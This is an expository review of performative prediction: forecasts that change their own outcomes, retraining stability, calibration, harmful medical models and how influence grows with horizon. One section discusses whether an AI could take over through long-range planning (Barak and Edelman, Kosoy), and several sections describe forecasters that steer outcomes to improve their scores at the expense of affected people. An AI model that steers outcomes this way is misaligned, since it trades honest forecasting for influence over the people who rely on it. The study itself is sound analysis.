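The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the revisions to settle. In the bank-run example, the newspaper's influence exceeds one for some forecasts, and its revisions still settle from both starting points, although they are no longer guaranteed to settle on the same forecast.

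This theorem assumes that only the model changes the data. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) let the data change for other reasons too. In each round, a share α of the data comes from a source that the model does not affect, and the rest responds to the model. This multiplies the factor εβ/γ by 1 − α. For example, a model with a factor of 1.2 fails the original condition, but if it has no effect on a quarter of the data, the factor falls to 0.9 and each retraining brings it closer to the stable model. However, the stable model now moves as the outside source changes, and the bank is always fitting the previous round's data, so fast outside changes make the data harder to predict. Lee and Zrnic's upper bound on the bank's accumulated extra error therefore grows with the total distance the stable model moves.

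### Learning and steering

A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data its use produces, but another model might have a lower error on the different data that its own use would produce. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is evaluated on the data its own use would produce.

In the bank-run example, the newspaper's expected Brier score is 0.09 if it publishes either 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.24 if it publishes 0.6. If it instead announced that a run is certain, the probability of a run would rise to 0.946 and the expected score would fall to 0.054, the lowest the newspaper can get. The optimal forecast therefore exaggerates the danger and makes a run more likely than any of the three correct forecasts does.

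Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's error into the error it would have if conditions stayed as they are and the change in error caused by the model's own effect on the data. They call reducing the first part learning and reducing the second part steering.

Suppose the newspaper has been publishing 0.6, which is correct and has an expected score of 0.24, and now switches to 1. If the probability of a run stayed at 0.6, the expected score would worsen to 0.40. But publishing 1 raises the probability to 0.946, which improves the score by 0.346, to 0.054. The new forecast is worse than the old one on the measure of learning, so all of the improvement from 0.24 to 0.054 comes from steering.

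Researchers disagree about whether to aim for stable or optimal models. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) turned from stability to optimality because stable models can have much higher error than necessary. Kehrenberg and colleagues also think the optimal model is typically more desirable. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer fixed points, because people can rely on a forecast to guide their decisions only if it matches what happens afterwards. They consider any incentive other than to predict honestly undesirable, even if the forecasts turn out roughly accurate.

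The bank-run example supports Oesterheld and colleagues, since the newspaper improves its score at the depositors' expense. Optimality is easier to defend if someone has chosen the error measure so that low values are good for the people affected. Perdomo notes that the measure can reward a particular outcome instead of accuracy. A school could then choose the model that leads to the most graduations, but it would no longer be asking for a forecast.

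Optimal models are also harder to find. A bank can check that its model is stable using only the data that the model has produced, but to check that it is optimal, the bank would have to know how every other possible model would do on its own data. It will never use most of those models. Miller and colleagues identify conditions under which the search is manageable. If the error, after accounting for each model's own effect, has only one low point, the bank can reach it by trying small changes and keeping those that help. Otherwise, it may get stuck with a poor model that no small change improves. If ordinary retraining settles on a model, that model will be stable, so an organisation may end up with a stable model without ever having compared it with the alternatives.

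### Forecasting without a smooth response

Organisations often create jumps by acting on a cutoff. Many public schools, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set figure, so a tiny change in the prediction can make a large difference to the outcome. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, explain why this is a problem with a simple case from the 2020 work, in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise. No forecast is stable, and a forecaster who retrains on the latest outcome will announce 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. They also cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that, when feedback is strong, finding a single stable model can be as hard as the hardest problems in PPAD, a class that includes finding the equilibrium of a general game. Computer scientists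 doubt that any algorithm can always solve such problems quickly.

Farina and Perdomo get around both problems by choosing among several models at random. The regret of an algorithm that updates a model after each observation is its total error minus the total error of the best single model chosen with hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever data arrive. Farina and Perdomo prove that if an organisation saves all the models such an algorithm produces and picks one at random for each prediction, this mixture becomes stable however people respond, meaning that no single model would do noticeably better on average on the data the mixture produces.

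In the example with the jump, retraining on the whole history of outcomes, rather than just the latest one, is a no-regret algorithm. A forecaster who starts at 0 will announce 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, settling close to one half. Farina and Perdomo think results like this help explain why common training methods tend to prevent runaway feedback loops.

In 2025 Perdomo showed how to find calibrated forecasts, a kind of correct forecast, without knowing the response function or assuming that it is continuous. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Perdomo's method uses algorithms that stay calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so they also stay calibrated however the public reacts.

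One such algorithm keeps a record of its past errors. If forecasts close to 100 per cent have been too low, it announces 100 per cent, and if forecasts close to 0 have been too high, it announces 0. Otherwise, its low forecasts have been too low and its high ones too high, so there must be a figure in between near which the errors cancel out, and the algorithm announces that figure. This is the 1954 argument again, except that the algorithm's weighting of its own errors has to be continuous, which its designer can ensure, and the method works however abrupt the public's reaction is. After *n* rounds the forecaster saves the *n* rules it has used and picks one at random for each new prediction. The remaining calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

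Perdomo then shows that such a forecaster can be useless. Suppose that publishing a forecast *p* makes the probability of an event *p* + 0.01 if *p* is at most 0.5, and *p* − 0.01 if *p* is higher. No single forecast is correct. But a forecaster who chooses at random between 0.5 and a number just above it will be almost perfectly calibrated, because the event happens 51 per cent of the time after one forecast and 49 per cent of the time after the other. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, the same as for forecasting coin tosses, and its forecasts explain none of the variance in the outcomes. Always announcing 0 would have made the event happen 1 per cent of the time and reduced the error to 0.01, and always announcing 1 would have given the same error.

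Perdomo concludes from this that a good forecaster should steer the outcome. That follows if a low error is the goal, but the example also shows a problem with that goal. Announcing 0 and announcing 1 give equally low errors, yet the event almost never happens after a forecast of 0 and almost always happens after a forecast of 1. If the event is a death or a default, whether it happens matters far more than how well anyone predicted it.

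### An accurate model that harms patients

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of radiotherapy for patients with advanced cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiation. A model trained on past patients will correctly predict short survival for this group. If doctors then reserve radiotherapy for patients with a better outlook, they withhold it from the people it would have helped most.

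Suppose a hospital used to give every patient radiotherapy. Of those with slow tumours, 80 per cent survived for six months, as did 50 per cent of those with fast tumours. The hospital adopts a model that predicts these figures, and stops treating anyone whose predicted chance of surviving six months is below 60 per cent. Without treatment, only 30 per cent of the patients with fast tumours survive that long.

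A common test of such a model takes one patient who survived and one who died, and checks whether the model gave the survivor a higher chance of survival, with ties counting as half. If the two tumour groups are the same size, the model's score rises from 66 per cent before the change to 75 per cent after it. The model appears to have improved because a fifth of the patients with fast tumours have died for lack of treatment.

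Checking the model's calibration would reveal the problem at first, because the model predicts 50 per cent survival for patients with fast tumours and only 30 per cent survive. But if the hospital then retrains the model, the model will predict 30 per cent, doctors will go on withholding treatment, and 30 per cent will survive. The model will be calibrated and performatively stable, but these patients will still be worse off than before the hospital had a model. As with the coma patients discussed earlier, the hospital's new records will not reveal the mistake.

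Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, then its use has not changed outcomes for any patient group it distinguishes, so it was useless for deciding on treatment.

The hospital needs to know how its patients would have done without the model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the 2020 framework cannot express this, because that framework compares models in use only with other models in use. The paper also gives conditions under which a predictor of what would happen without the system is stable, although it does not have the lowest error once the system is in use. A hospital could measure the model's effect directly by giving the model only to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

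### Learning from people who have already reacted

Most of this theory is about the effect of predictions on a whole population, but a forecaster usually has data on only some of the people. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask how well a model will do on new people when those in its training data have already reacted to its earlier predictions. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite. For example, a navigation company might test its app in San Francisco, where drivers make its predictions come true, and then find that drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite of what it predicts.

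Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how much worse the model can do on the wider population, and these limits get looser as more of the sample reacts. So when a job centre uses predictions to decide who gets training, the more people it helps, the less it can learn from their records about job seekers who have not yet had the same help.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with the records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within two weeks, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3 per cent. If those changes count as reactions to a model, the model's error on the wider population could exceed its training error by up to about 0.3, measured in log loss. (Giving every case a probability of 50 per cent produces a log loss of 0.69.) Only 0.01 of that gap comes from the limited sample size, and the rest comes from the reaction. This is a worst-case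 figure, and the actual gap is probably much smaller. Rodemann and colleagues offer the calculation as an illustration, not as a finding about German job centres, because historical records of predictions are usually unavailable.

They also conclude that if nobody knows how people respond, the first model, which learned from people who had not yet reacted, has the strongest guarantee of working on new people. This fits poorly with the idea of retraining a model until it is stable. The later data still help the forecaster estimate how many people will react.

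### What Soros would dispute

The 1954 theorem requires the forecaster to know the response function. The theory of retraining does not, but in its basic form it still assumes that the function stays the same, so that using the same model twice produces the same distribution of data. Soros denies this, as his argument from fallibility requires. Lee and Zrnic's framework accommodates only part of his view, because it lets the world change by itself but keeps a fixed rule for how people respond to the model. Someone who accepts Soros's view can agree with every proof and still doubt that the distribution map for a financial market stays the same long enough for anyone to learn it.

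The algorithms behind Perdomo's result are a better answer to Soros than the fixed points of 1954. They stay calibrated whatever the outcomes are, even if people keep changing how they react to forecasts, as long as the forecaster keeps updating. If it stops updating and relies on its saved rules, calibration again depends on people's reactions staying the same.

But this guarantee is about averages over many forecasts. It is quite useful to a lender that makes thousands of predictions a week and soon learns which borrowers have missed a payment, but much less so to someone forecasting financial crises, who may see only a handful in a lifetime. Calibration is also less than an investor wants, because in a world without feedback, a forecaster could achieve it by announcing the long-run frequency of crashes every year, with no idea when the next one will come. Soros's theory cannot time a crash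 either.

The basic framework also assumes that people have finished reacting to one model before the next data arrive, whereas some reactions take years.

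## Whether a forecaster's influence grows with the horizon

How long people take to react varies widely, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note. Traffic will probably settle within hours after navigation systems start recommending different routes, while loan applicants may need years to learn how best to respond to a bank's model. Applicants have almost no time to react to a forecast of next week's defaults, but plenty of time to react to a forecast of defaults in five years. This extra time can give a forecaster more influence over more distant outcomes, but some forecasts lose their influence long before the outcome arrives.

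### Why influence might grow

A forecast can change little over a short horizon, because the present state of the world largely determines the outcome. If a health ministry forecasts how many doctors will qualify next year, hardly anyone who hears the forecast can change that number, because those doctors are already in medical school. If the ministry forecasts a shortage in fifteen years, pupils can choose medicine and universities can add places, so the forecast may well prevent the shortage.

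People may need time to act on a forecast, even if they hear it immediately. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, give the example of a bank whose model predicts that people with more open credit lines are more likely to repay. Applicants can improve their chances of getting a loan by opening more credit lines, but this takes a while, so the bank's data change gradually before settling. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Time-Series Forecasting*, describe a longer process for COVID-19, in which a forecast of many deaths leads to stricter rules, people then move around less, and after a further delay fewer die. This process is too slow for a forecast of tomorrow's deaths to affect its own outcome.

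A longer horizon also gives the chain time to repeat, with each change in deaths leading to new forecasts and new behaviour. But more rounds don't always produce a larger total effect. If falling deaths lead to optimistic forecasts and people start going out again, the second round will undo part of the first round's effect.

Effects accumulate more reliably when each period's outcome carries over into the next. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, give an example in which the outcome equals 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the published forecast. Suppose ε is 0.6 and the forecaster permanently raises the forecast by one unit. The outcome is 0.6 higher after one period and 0.96 higher after two, because 60% of the first increase carries over and the forecast adds another 0.6. The increase is about 1.18 after three periods and eventually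 approaches 1.5.

The first period understates this forecaster's influence. As explained earlier, a forecaster who publishes one number and keeps correcting it is sure to settle if its influence is less than one in size. The first-period influence of 0.6 meets this condition, but the long-run influence of ε/(1 − ε), or 1.5, does not. Brown and colleagues show that retraining in this example fails to converge whenever ε is above one half, the value at which the long-run influence reaches one.

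Finally, a forecast keeps gaining users while it stays published. Another forecaster may average it into their own forecast, or a city may base its budget on it, and a builder may then rely on that budget. Eventually, some of the people acting on the forecast will never have heard of it.

### A forecast that stays published

Another of Brown and colleagues' examples makes it possible to put numbers on the argument for growth. In each period, a fraction *d* of the population takes up its response to the current model, and the rest of the population stays as it was. Brown and colleagues were studying retraining, but the same rule applies to a public forecast. If the forecaster publishes one number and never changes it, the share of the outcome that the forecast has shaped after *H* periods is

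1 − (1 − d)^H.

Suppose *d* is 5 per cent a month. The forecast shapes 5 per cent of the outcome in the first month. In the second, it shapes 5 per cent of the remaining 95 per cent, which brings the total to 9.75 per cent. The total is 26 per cent at six months and 46 per cent at twelve, passes one half during the fourteenth month, and reaches 95 per cent at sixty.

The forecast's influence is this share multiplied by how strongly people react once they respond. If the outcome would rise by half a unit for each unit of the forecast once everyone had responded, the influence would be 0.13 at six months, 0.23 at twelve and 0.48 at sixty.

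These figures are an illustration, since the 5 per cent is made up, and they depend on several assumptions:

- The forecast stays public and unchanged for the whole period.
- People keep responding at the same rate, whether the forecast is a week old or four years old.
- The response itself stays the same, so someone who reacts in year five does what they would have done in year one.
- Nothing else changes the outcome in the meantime.

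Brown and colleagues' general results also require the population to settle into a stable state if the same model stays in use. Otherwise the population might alternate between two states forever, and a forecast's measured effect would depend on whether the month was odd or even.

The shape of the curve depends on when each part of the population responds. In a third example from the same paper, the population consists of equal groups that hear about a new model one after another. With twenty groups and one new group responding each month, the share is again 5 per cent after one month, but 30 per cent after six, 60 per cent after twelve and 100 per cent after twenty. For the doctors, the curve would stay near zero for years, until students who had reacted to the forecast began to qualify.

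All these curves rise because the forecast stays published. In the same model, a forecast that is replaced loses influence over time. If *d* is 5 per cent and the forecaster replaces the first number after a month, that number shapes 5 per cent of the outcome at that point. Its share then falls as people switch to the new number, to 2.8 per cent after a year and 0.2 per cent after five years.

### A forecast that people forget

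Many forecasts make the news once and then drop out of sight. Suppose a forecaster publishes a number and never mentions it again. Let *k* be its effect on the outcome in the first month, per unit of the forecast. Let *a* be the share of people's attention to the forecast that survives from one month to the next, and *r* the share of any change in the outcome that survives. After *H* months, the forecast's influence is

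k(r^H − a^H) / (r − a).

The formula adds up what is left of each month's push. If *k* is 0.05, *r* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.8, the first month's push is 0.05, of which 0.045 survives to the second month. By then the forecast has 80 per cent of its original attention, so it adds 0.04, for a total of 0.085. The influence peaks at about 0.135 at six to seven months, then falls to 0.11 at a year and 0.04 at two years. It rises while each new push is larger than the amount lost from earlier ones, and falls later because the forecast gets little attention and the outcome is returning to where it would have been.

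These numbers are also invented. Changing *k* raises or lowers the whole curve but doesn't move the peak, which depends only on *r* and *a*.

The calculation for a standing forecast is a special case of this one. If attention never lapses (*a* = 1), *k* = *d*, and *r* = 1 − *d*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *d*)^H. People who disagree about whether influence grows or fades can therefore agree on how forecasts work and differ only on how long people pay attention and how long the effects last.

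Both calculations assume that a forecast has the same initial effect at every horizon, which is often false. People tend to look up a forecast when they have a decision to make. A poll a week before an election reaches voters who are making up their minds, while a forecast four years ahead reaches mostly enthusiasts. People also have less reason to act on a long-range forecast if such forecasts have usually been wrong. Both considerations make *k* smaller at long horizons. Decisions that people have to make years in advance, such as whether to train as a doctor, are exceptions because a long-range forecast may be the only guide available.

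Outside causes can also come to determine more of the outcome over time. In Lee and Zrnic's framework, the share of the outcome outside the forecaster's control, α, can change from one round to the next. Suppose a standing forecast gains responses at 5 per cent a month, as before, while outside causes take over 3 per cent of the remaining outcome each month, so that α reaches 31 per cent after a year and 84 per cent after five. The forecast then shapes 32 per cent of the outcome at twelve months, about 35 per cent at its peak around month nineteen, and 15 per cent at sixty. Under these conditions, the forecast eventually loses its influence even if it stays published.

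An outside cause reduces a forecaster's influence if it replaces people's response to the forecast, but not if it only adds to the outcome. Suppose a football match brings 10,000 more cars to the bridge in the traffic example. Raising the announced forecast by 100 cars still keeps 50 cars at home, so the forecaster's influence is unchanged, though its effect is harder to notice. If the city closes the bridge, the announcement has no influence on traffic there. People often confuse these cases when they say that shocks "drown out" a forecast.

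### Having an effect and aiming it

A forecast can have a large effect that nobody could have chosen in advance. Pinball is an extreme example. Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the disks on the table. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom is as large as the disks. By the same arithmetic, moving the ball by the width of an atom at launch can change its path entirely 12 bounces later. The player's influence grows with each bounce, but the player can't use it to send the ball to a chosen place.

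Influence is aimable to the extent that the forecaster can tell in advance which way a forecast will move the outcome. Suppose that raising a forecast will move the outcome by an amount *m*, and the forecaster picks the direction correctly with probability *p*. On average, the outcome moves by (2*p* − 1)*m* in the direction the forecaster wants. If the forecaster is guessing, *p* is one half and this average is zero, however large *m* is. Suppose its standing forecast has an influence of 0.26 at six months, where it picks the direction correctly with probability 0.9, and 0.95 at five years, where that probability is 0.6. Its aimable influence is then 0.21 at six months and 0.19 at five years, so it has slightly less control at five years even though its influence is almost four times as large.

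Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, give a general reason to expect this. They were arguing against the idea that an AI system could outmanoeuvre humanity with long-range plans too complicated for people to follow. They think better information processing brings diminishing returns as the horizon gets longer, because people are hard to predict and small differences can have large consequences. Their main example is weather forecasting. Elaborate computer models easily beat simple rules over a few days, but further ahead every method falls back towards the long-run average, and extra skill adds almost nothing. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice that forecasters should concentrate on a "Goldilocks zone" of questions, where effort helps most, and skip those that are too easy or hopeless.

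Barak and Edelman's other evidence seems weaker. On Swedish army entrance tests, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that such skill matters less in long-range decisions than in medicine. But companies choose their leaders for many other reasons, and we can't tell from the figures what a much more capable planner would achieve in the same job.

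In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Vanessa Kosoy objected that the argument from chaos applies only to bounded systems like the weather, whose long-run behavior doesn't depend on where they started. Wealth and technology have no such bound on the relevant scale, and they have been growing for a very long time. Kosoy added that the state a fast process settles into helps determine how slower ones develop, so a planner can start from the slow changes it wants and work back to the fast processes that would cause them. Barak replied that the future has a predictable part, for which a simple baseline is the best guide, and a chaotic part that is just noise in the long run. Kosoy was doubtful without a more rigorous version of this argument.

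Barak and Edelman claim that skill gives a planner little advantage over others at long range. Even if that is right, it is less reassuring about a forecaster than about a grand strategist, because everyone could still have some influence at that range. If simple rules are the best guide to the distant future, a forecaster that steers outcomes needs only those rules, and it can use them as well as anyone. Another commenter in the same discussion suggested that extra intelligence helps most at intermediate horizons, where good predictions are possible but hard to make. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the advantage in steering is also greatest there.

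### Knowing only the direction

A forecaster can know which way a forecast pushes an outcome without being able to predict the outcome. A doctor knows that smoking makes lung cancer more likely, but can't say whether a particular smoker will get it. Someone who publishes gloomy forecasts about a bank may have no idea whether the bank will exist in five years, but can be fairly sure that the forecasts hurt its chances. Most of the unpredictable events of those five years would have happened whatever the forecaster published, so they matter much less when comparing the effects of two possible forecasts than when predicting whether the bank will survive.

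It is also possible to estimate long-run effects without waiting for them. Izzo and colleagues propose an algorithm that makes small changes to a model and records how the population responds. From these records, it estimates the immediate effect of a change and the share of the population's state that carries over from one period to the next. In the simplest case, the long-run effect is

immediate effect / (1 − carry-over).

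A standing forecast with an immediate effect of 0.05 and a carry-over of 0.95 has a long-run influence of 1. A forecaster could calculate this after some months of data, years before the full effect appeared.

However, the calculation is very sensitive to errors in the carry-over. If the forecaster estimates the carry-over at 0.90, the long-run influence comes out at 0.5, and if it estimates 0.97, the influence comes out at 1.67. An error of a few percentage points can halve the estimated influence or increase it by two thirds, but the sign stays the same as long as the estimated carry-over is below 1. So a forecaster could be badly wrong about the size of its long-run effect and still push in the direction it intended.

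The main weakness in this reply is that the direction of the effect may change over time. Izzo and colleagues' method assumes that people keep reacting by the same rule. That assumption fails for Levmore's market oracle, described earlier, because a warning lowers the value of existing investments at first and raises returns later. A forecast of a doctor shortage might similarly attract so many students that a glut follows and deters the next generation. Someone trying to steer the outcome who had studied only the first few years would push it the wrong way. The trade-off that Rodemann and colleagues describe between changing the world and learning from it also applies here, because once everyone has acted on a forecast, there is nobody left to compare them with.

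### Correcting the forecast along the way

A steerer that can publish repeatedly doesn't need a plan that works years ahead, because it can watch what happens after each forecast and adjust the next one. In *Prediction*, Millner and Heyen (2020) studied a related problem, in which a decision-maker keeps adjusting to a changing environment and each adjustment has a cost. They found that short-run predictability can matter much more than long-run predictability, even when long-run uncertainty and adjustment costs are large. In a summary by the American Economic Association, Millner advises decision-makers to "keep conscious of the fact that you can always adjust". Their decision-maker adapts to change rather than trying to cause it, but a steerer can also replace one long prediction with many short ones.

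Good pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that returns it to them, so they rarely have to predict more than one shot. In the LessWrong discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one commenter argued that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for each other. The commenter's example was a fusion reactor, whose hot plasma is highly chaotic but is kept in place by fast and fairly crude control systems. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, a chaotic system that rapid vibration can hold upright.

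Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that any limit on an arbitrarily capable system also applies to less capable ones. But a limit on predicting something is not the same as a limit on controlling it. A pinball player can steer the ball with the flippers without being able to predict where it would be after 12 bounces if left untouched.

The analogy is weaker for slow outcomes, because frequent corrections help only if their effects show up quickly. A plasma controller can measure the result of each adjustment almost at once, but a ministry that has overstated a doctor shortage won't see the extra doctors for years, and by then several more classes will have started training. The ministry can track an earlier sign, such as applications to medical school, but this helps only to the extent that applications predict the final number of doctors. Long-range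 forecasts leave time for slow reactions such as training more doctors, but that slowness also makes the forecasts' effects harder to correct.

### What decides between the two curves

The forecaster's influence depends mainly on four things, all of which an outsider could check. The effects of the first two are clearest when only one changes at a time. The second column of this table gives the influence of the forgotten forecast from the earlier example. In the third column, the forecaster renews the forecast every month, so people keep paying attention to it. In the fourth, people still forget the forecast, but every change in the outcome is permanent.

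| Months to the outcome | Published once | Renewed monthly | Published once, with permanent effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A forecast that is renewed has about twelve times as much influence at two years as one that is not. Continued use is what renews a forecast. For example, lenders renew a credit score each time they look it up, which they do for every application. A report that stays on a website but has no readers is equivalent to a withdrawn report.

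How long a change in the outcome persists matters nearly as much. If a forecast changes only a share price, traders who notice the mistake may reverse the change within days, whereas a bank that closes because of a forecast usually stays closed. An outsider can estimate persistence by measuring how long the outcome took to return to normal after past disturbances unrelated to forecasts. If a change shrinks by 10 per cent each month, half of it is gone after about six and a half months.

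Some changes grow instead of fading, as in Soros's booms. Suppose each change in the outcome grows by 10 per cent a month, so that *r* is 1.1, and people forget the forecast as quickly as before. The forecast's influence would be 0.51 after a year and 1.64 after two, although almost nobody would remember it by then. No real outcome can grow like this indefinitely, but while the growth lasts, a single forecast can influence a distant outcome more than a near one.

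Doubling the number of people who act on a forecast roughly doubles its influence at every horizon, so audience size affects the strength of the influence more than how it varies with the horizon. A growing audience does change that relationship, because each month's effect on the outcome can then be larger than the last. Readership can be a misleading guide to influence, since one finance minister who acts on a forecast may change the outcome more than a million readers who can't act on it.

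Rival influences include other forecasters as well as wars, new laws and changes in fashion. If people can choose among a dozen polls, one pollster who exaggerates will have little effect, and even less once newer polls appear. A central bank's forecast has fewer competitors. But counting rivals can overstate the competition, because forecasters often copy each other. If eleven of the dozen pollsters adjust their figures towards the best-known one's, the public will see twelve similar figures and may take the agreement as independent confirmation.

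## What measured cases show about influence over time

The most reliable way to measure a forecast's influence is to randomly assign people to see different forecasts. To learn how that influence depends on the horizon, researchers must also measure the outcome at several times. Hardly anyone has done both with a public forecast, so most of the evidence comes from cases that allow only part of the comparison.

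### Inflation forecasts

The committee that sets a central bank's interest rates uses inflation forecasts from the bank's staff. If the staff predict high inflation, the committee may raise rates and so prevent it, which makes the forecast self-defeating. But higher rates take a long time to reduce inflation. They make new loans more expensive, so households and firms gradually postpone purchases. Firms with fewer customers then hold down prices and wages, which many of them review only once a year. A staff forecast can therefore have a much larger effect on inflation the following year than on inflation next quarter, when its effect is small.

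The economists Tomas Havranek and Marek Rusnak pooled 67 published studies of this lag in 2013. On average, a rate rise had its largest downward effect on prices after 29 months. The lag was 25 to 50 months in developed economies and 10 to 20 months in post-communist ones.

Inflation is the rate at which prices change, so once prices have reached that lowest point, the interest rate rise is no longer reducing inflation. Its effect on the price level grows for more than two years, while its effect on inflation peaks earlier and then fades. Influence can therefore seem to grow or fade depending on whether someone has forecast the price level or inflation.

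These are estimates of the influence of interest rates. The influence of a forecast also depends on how far the committee changes rates because of it, which the staff may not know in advance. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2026), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, show that this uncertainty can make a biased forecast the best one. In their model, inflation is

y = θ + a + ε,

where θ is the level inflation is heading for, *a* is the effect of the committee's action, and ε is noise that nobody can predict. The staff know θ, but the committee has to infer it from the forecast. The committee then closes a fraction *x* of the gap between θ and its target. The staff know the average and variance of *x*, but not its value this time.

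Suppose inflation will reach 4 per cent unless the committee acts, and the target is 2. The committee takes the staff's forecast at face value and is equally likely to lower inflation by a tenth or nine tenths of the gap between the forecast and the target. If the staff publish 3.33, inflation will be 3.87 or 2.80 before noise, so the forecast is right on average. If they publish 3.24, inflation averages 3.38, so the forecast is slightly too low, but the expected squared error, leaving out the noise, falls from 0.284 to 0.266. The error falls because the committee sees a smaller gap, so its two possible reactions differ less and inflation is easier to predict. The staff improve their score by influencing inflation, even though the score is an ordinary squared error and they have no preference about inflation.

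The bias remains even if the committee understands this and allows for it. With the same numbers, the staff end up publishing 2.6, the committee correctly infers that inflation is heading for 4, and inflation averages 3.0. Publishing 2.75 would look unbiased to the staff, but the committee would read it as a warning of 4.5 and react more strongly. The bias disappears only if the staff know exactly how the committee will react and can therefore publish a fixed point.

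Economists often test forecasts by fitting a line to past forecasts and outcomes. Without feedback, the line for a good forecast has a slope of one, meaning that when the forecast is a point higher, the outcome is a point higher on average. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu fitted such lines to Federal Reserve staff forecasts of inflation four quarters ahead, using ten years of data at a time. The slope was around one from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, and again at the end of the 1990s. By the mid-2000s it was clearly negative, and in the last years before 2020 it was indistinguishable from zero. The average error also stayed positive or negative for long periods before changing sign.

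Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu suggest feedback as one of several possible explanations for the flat slope. If the committee closes the whole gap on average, inflation averages 2 per cent whatever the staff predict, so their forecasts look worthless even though the committee relied on them.

The economists Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan found in 2016 that the Fed's forecasts stopped passing tests of rationality around 2005 at almost all horizons. If the committee's reaction to the forecasts were the main cause, those for the next quarter or two should have held up better, because changes in interest rates would not have had time to affect the outcomes. The failure at almost all horizons suggests that something else was also going wrong.

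In 1997 Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford described a related problem for a central bank that relies on private forecasters. Suppose the forecasters expect inflation to reach 4 per cent unless the bank acts, but trust the bank to bring it down to 2. If they forecast 2, the bank sees no need to act and inflation rises to 4, whereas if they forecast 4, the bank acts and inflation is 2. Bernanke and Woodford argued that there may be no equilibrium in which the forecasts remain informative. The problem should be worst at horizons of a year or more, since the bank can do very little about next month's inflation.

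### Epidemic projections

On 23 September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a projection that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015 if nobody intervened further or changed their behaviour. Allowing for unreported cases raised the projection to 1.4 million. By that date the two countries had reported about 19,000 cases.

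The CDC had projected what would happen without a response. People sometimes cite the projection as a forecast that prevented its own outcome, but because there was a response, the result doesn't show whether the projection was right. The same publication included a scenario in which about 70 per cent of patients were in treatment centres or otherwise kept from infecting others, and in that scenario the epidemic had almost ended by January.

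The gap between 550,000 and 19,000 is also a poor measure of the projection's influence, for two reasons.

A week before the projection came out, President Obama had announced that the United States would send about 3,000 troops to help, and Liberians were already changing how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. New cases in Liberia peaked around the time the projection was released. The New York Times later reported that the 11 treatment units the American military built there had treated only 28 Ebola patients. The projection may have brought in money and staff, especially for Sierra Leone, where the epidemic peaked later, but it can hardly have caused a decline in Liberia that began so soon.

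The projection could also have been far too high even if nobody had responded. The CDC estimated that cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. Over 120 days, cases would grow 64-fold if they doubled every 20 days and 256-fold if they doubled every 15, so a five-day error in the doubling time could make the projection wrong by a factor of four.

Short-range forecasts of COVID-19 deaths had much less opportunity to change their outcomes, because deaths lag behind changes in behaviour. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of deaths over the next few weeks from dozens of research groups. Most people who would die in the next two weeks already had the virus when the groups made their forecasts.

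Estee Cramer and colleagues reported in 2022 that the error of these forecasts was three to five times as large at 20 weeks as at one week. Error would grow with the horizon even if nobody reacted to the forecasts, because new variants and policy changes are harder to foresee further ahead. Errors in weather forecasts also grow with the horizon, though the forecasts don't affect the weather. People have more time to react to longer forecasts, which could also increase the error, but the larger error is not enough to tell whether they did. Testing whether influence grows with the horizon would require comparing places that received different forecasts for reasons unrelated to their epidemics.

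### Moore's law as a plan

Moore's law may be the best-known candidate for a self-fulfilling forecast over a long horizon. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for at least ten years. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years, and chipmakers roughly kept to that pace for decades.

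The chip industry certainly used the trend as a target. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals, testing equipment and design software from different companies. These suppliers need to be ready at about the same time, because one that is two years early has no customers and one that is two years late delays everyone else. From the early 1990s, the American industry published a shared roadmap with the expected date of each generation and the technical problems to solve by then. The roadmap became international later in the decade. It covered about the next 15 years, and the industry revised it regularly until the last edition in 2016.

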